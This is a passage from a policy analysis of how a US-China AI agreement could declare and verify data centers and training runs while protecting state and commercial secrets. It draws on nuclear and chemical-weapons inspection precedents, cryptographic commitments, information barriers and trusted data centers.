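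Harack and colleagues say that the harm from openness depends partly on what other states can monitor on their own. Rivals may already know where the big sites are, but satellites don't show Site A's cable routes, so declaring those routes could still reveal a secret.

Another reply is that hiding a site is also risky, because rivals have not promised to spare undeclared sites. Suppose they would attack half of the undeclared sites they found, and would break their promise and attack 5% of declared sites. Declaring a site would then be safer than hiding it whenever the chance of discovery was above 10%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the register depends on rivals being good at finding hidden sites and fairly trustworthy.

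### Daley's case

Daley, the chief AI officer of a Canadian university, argues that measures to reassure a rival and measures to protect secrets can undermine each other. He begins with the early 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some suspicious sites. The Soviet leader Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven.

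Each number was a government's political judgment about how much doubt to accept, not a seismologist's. Inspections also created opportunities for spying. The two sides disagreed about procedures and wording as well, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspections.

Daley applies this history to a reference agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set size in advance. Companies would keep tamper-evident records of what their chips did. A joint secretariat would receive narrow reports from these records, compare them with chip inventories, and request access if the evidence suggested a breach. Daley expects a loop:

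1. The inspected state fears that its reports reveal more than compliance, so it restricts them.
2. The other state becomes less certain that there are no undeclared runs.
3. Opponents of the agreement in that state use the uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the original fear of spying.

Better technology can make this worse, because AI that is good at finding forbidden runs in the records is also good at finding secrets in them. Suppose Site A's operator reported just one number a week, the share of chips working on the declared run. If the share fell from 95% to 20% in the fifth week and stayed there, a rival could guess that the run was in trouble and the model would be late. Daley warns that rivals could learn more by combining such reports with satellite images and data on power and hiring. The inspected state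 must also consider what future AI could infer from the reports the secretariat keeps.

Opponents of an agreement can base their case on real technical doubts. In the debate over a nuclear test ban, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but how practical it was depended on assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents chose the assumptions that made cheating easiest and treated any remaining chance of it as disqualifying. Opponents of an AI agreement could argue the same way about the possibility of a hidden cluster of 5,000 chips.

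Daley argues from history and doesn't estimate how strong the loop would be for AI. His argument is most convincing for training code and compute plans, where more proof usually requires revealing more secrets. It is weaker for chip counts. Inspectors at Site A could detect a fraud half as large by opening 559 servers instead of 291, which would expose few additional secrets. Better verification methods can also make agreement easier. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with helping to make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty possible.

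Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to have the monitoring system separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected state check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. He concedes that nobody knows whether this can work against a state.

He also wants experts to test what each method detects and what it leaks before negotiators take fixed positions. Scientists did such work for two decades before the nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996, which is still not in force. For AI, this work would need to go much faster. The US-China dialogue could be a place to start, although it has no verification mechanism, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out.

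### Sealed declarations

A state could deposit cryptographic commitments to its register and open individual entries only on demand. Suppose Country X commits to a list of 400 sites. If a rival's satellite finds a data center, Country X has to open the matching entry, and if there isn't one, it has broken the agreement. Inspectors could also open 29 random entries a year, which would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry if 10% of the list were false. The other 371 sites would stay secret that year, but after ten yearly samples inspectors would have seen about half the list.

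Short entries need extra protection because a rival can guess them, even when they are hashed. A country the size of China contains about 100 billion squares of 10 by 10 meters. A good graphics card can compute 10 billion hashes a second, so it could try every square in about 10 seconds and find the one that matches a hashed location. To prevent this, the state has to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

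Commitments are a mature technology, but a sealed AI register is only an idea. Sealing also loses two of the main benefits of declaring, because rivals can't spare a site they don't know about or object to a training plan they can't read. It therefore suits serial numbers and datasets better than the plan for a large run.

### Limiting who can read a declaration

The IAEA already limits who can read what states declare. Its rules, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), allow it to request only the minimum information it needs. It must not publish what it learns or pass it to any state, but it may give specific information to its Board and to staff who need it. A state can keep especially sensitive design papers on its own premises for inspectors to read, as Japan did with the Rokkasho drawings. A state can also reject individual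 inspectors, but the Board can take up the matter if repeated rejections would impede inspections. The Additional Protocol requires the IAEA to have rules for handling confidential information, terms of employment that protect it, and procedures for suspected leaks.

An AI agreement could use similar tiers. The public might learn only how many sites a state had declared, while the verifying body received the register. A few named inspectors could study the network maps, and nobody could take training code out of the building. But inspectors who read the code could still remember what was in it. Tiers are also less useful when the rival's inspectors have to read the most sensitive material, as they would under the MIRI draft.

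The nuclear exception for military use would be dangerous to copy. A state may remove nuclear material from safeguards for a military use that the treaty doesn't forbid, such as powering a submarine, and the IAEA isn't entitled to classified knowledge of that use. If an AI agreement had the same exception, a state could declare 50,000 chips to be military and stop reporting how it used them.

### Managed access

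Under managed access, inspectors enter a sensitive place while the host hides things that are unrelated to the inspection. Both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the IAEA's Additional Protocol provide for this. During a challenge inspection under the Convention, the host may:

- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment
- log off computers
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain listed chemicals
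- have inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of seeing them all
- admit only certain inspectors to particular areas, in exceptional cases

In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that what it hid is unrelated to the suspected violation. The Additional Protocol similarly forbids managed access arrangements that would prevent the IAEA from giving credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear activity.

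These rules would work well for counting chips. Site A's operator could switch off its screens and cover customers' names while inspectors opened the servers. The rules would be much less useful for finding out what the chips compute, because they allow a host to log off computers at a chemical plant, and inspectors at Site A would need to examine the computers.

### Information barriers and jointly examined devices

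An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows only an agreed result. Inspectors have used simple radiation detectors in a similar way. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) recounts that the INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had the same first stage, and that inspectors told the two apart by their neutron signatures.

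From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment for checking plutonium in closed containers. The equipment would take detailed measurements but show inspectors only a green or red light for questions such as whether the plutonium was weapons-grade. The partners demonstrated prototypes but never used them for inspections under an agreement.

Help Net Security argues that nothing measurable from outside shows whether an AI model would escalate a conflict. This is a serious problem for a treaty on how military AI behaves, but it matters less for a declaration that mostly covers chips, data and computing.

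Both sides have to trust the device. The host worries that it secretly records more than it shows, and inspectors worry that someone has rigged it to always show green. If the two sides test it one after the other, whoever has it last can tamper with it. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a facility where engineers from both states examine equipment together. The two sides could also build several identical devices, choose one at random to install, and take another apart.

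Versions for AI are still proposals. Baker and colleagues describe network taps and sensors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would capture the traffic between a data center's clusters and the outside world. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests privacy-preserving devices that governments could install even in military data centers. But states could continue an AI race in secret in data centers without these devices.

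### A data center that both sides trust

Code and data are too complex for a red or green light unless a computer examines them first. Harack and colleagues propose that this happen in a neutral data center overseen by both sides:

1. While Site A trains its model, trusted hardware there produces commitments to the code, data and results.
2. The developer later brings the original files to the neutral data center, which checks them against the commitments.
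3. The verifier's software tests the files, for example by searching for forbidden data or re-running part of the training.
4. Only the agreed result leaves the data center.

*AI Verification* (Harack 2026) explains that the verifier has secrets too. A test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain such knowledge, and a developer who saw the questions could train the model to pass. Both sides could therefore inspect the software that runs the tests while the verifier keeps the questions secret. They can also check in advance what the software will store and transmit, which is an advantage over using human inspectors.

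Some of the technology for protecting these secrets exists. Confidential computing, which recent Nvidia chips support, protects data while a chip processes it. According to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, it also lets outsiders verify what code is running. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated how several organizations can inspect code together and then run it on their private data. Harack thinks this is enough to start verifying commercial models, but he wouldn't rely on it to protect state secrets from a great power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the gap between commercial systems and ones that could resist a state with physical access as substantial but narrowing.

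Nobody has built the neutral data center. Scher and Thiergart warn that both sides would need to be confident that no company in the supply chain had put a back door in the chips, and that gaining this confidence might take years of joint work. Open-source processors are easier to inspect but much slower. Several layers of ordinary security around untrusted chips might be enough.

Baker and colleagues suggest using small trusted clusters. These are probably easier to secure, but their size would limit how much they could check. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would take about 60 days to re-run 29 one-hour segments of Site A's training, slightly longer than the original run. It would take a day to re-run 29 one-minute segments.

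The location is also a problem because the data center would hold secrets from both sides, and a host country that left the agreement could seize it. A third country might be a safer host, but developers would then have to send their most valuable files abroad.

### What companies and their customers would have to do

Private companies hold much of the information that a treaty would require states to declare. In Daley's reference agreement, national law would bind AI laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters. The closest American precedent is how the United States carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. A chemical plant's owner, operator or senior manager is responsible for sending the plant's declaration to the Commerce Department, and the government submits the national declaration.

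No single company at Site A could honestly sign for everything. The property company, the cloud company and the AI developer could each sign for the part it knows and be liable under national law for errors in that part. Other states would still hold the United States responsible for the whole declaration.

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 set civil fines of up to $5,000 for record-keeping violations and $25,000 for obstructing an inspection. Deliberate violations can also lead to prison. A $25,000 fine is less than 1% of what Site A's chips cost to rent for a day, so an AI law would need much larger fines, perhaps linked to the cost of the run. The law should also give companies a short time to correct honest mistakes without penalty.

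The Act shows how the United States could let foreign inspectors into private property. The government first asks for the owner's consent. If the owner refuses, a routine inspection requires an administrative warrant, and a challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The need for a warrant could delay an urgent inspection of a suspected AI site, especially if the evidence came from a foreign intelligence service that didn't want to show it to an American judge.

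The Act also protects companies by exempting the information they submit from public-records requests and letting them sue the US government if an inspector discloses their trade secrets. But the president can refuse an inspection on national security grounds, an exception that the Convention doesn't contain. If an AI agreement allowed the same exception, either side could use it to block inspections of the sites its rival most wanted to see.

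Someone also has to pay for interruptions. Under the IAEA's model agreement, the agency reimburses extraordinary expenses caused by its requests if it agreed to beforehand.

A company might fear its own government as much as a foreign one. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could hinder innovation and concentrate information and power, which is partly why they would limit it to large-scale computing.

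A cloud company can report how many chips each customer rents, but it often can't see how the customer uses them. It may sell confidential computing as a guarantee that it can't look. Large customers would therefore have to sign declarations about their own work, and the law would have to override any promises of secrecy in their contracts.

When a customer rents chips abroad, two states might have to file declarations. IAEA safeguards cover peaceful nuclear activities on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or under its control anywhere. If an AI agreement copied this rule and a state-controlled Chinese company rented chips in Malaysia, Malaysia would declare the chips and China would declare the training run. Inspectors could then compare the two declarations.

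Passing the necessary laws could take longer than negotiators expect. The United States didn't submit its industrial declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention until 2000, three years after the Convention took effect, because Congress first had to pass an implementing law and officials had to write the regulations. The MIRI draft would give states 120 days to submit their registers.
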